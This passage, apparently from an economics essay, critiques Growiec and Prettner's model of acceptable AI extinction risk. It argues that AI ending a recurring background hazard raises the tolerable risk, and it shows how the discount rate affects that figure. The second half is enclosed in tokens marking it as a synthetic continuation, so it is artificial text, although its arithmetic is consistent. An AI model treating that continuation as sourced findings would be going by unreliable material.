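Growiec and Prettner recognise that AI might reduce other extinction risks, which would make the gamble more attractive. They give this little weight because the danger from AI seems several orders of magnitude greater than the background hazard. But the background hazard recurs every year, whereas the risk from AI is largely one-off. A hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to a 10% chance of catastrophe in about 105 years.

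If that hazard is added to Growiec and Prettner's model, so that humanity faces it without AI and a successful takeover would end it, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 3.5%. With a discount rate of 0.2%, the lowest they consider, it rises from 0.08% to about 33%.

The discount rate matters so much because a high rate gives the distant future little weight. At 3% a year, a constant level of welfare that lasts forever is worth about 33 years of that welfare today, or 32 if the chance of it ending, ε, is 1 in 1,000 each year. At 0.2%, the figures are 500 and 333 years. A planner using the higher rate therefore values an absorbing state almost the same as one that will probably end within a thousand years.
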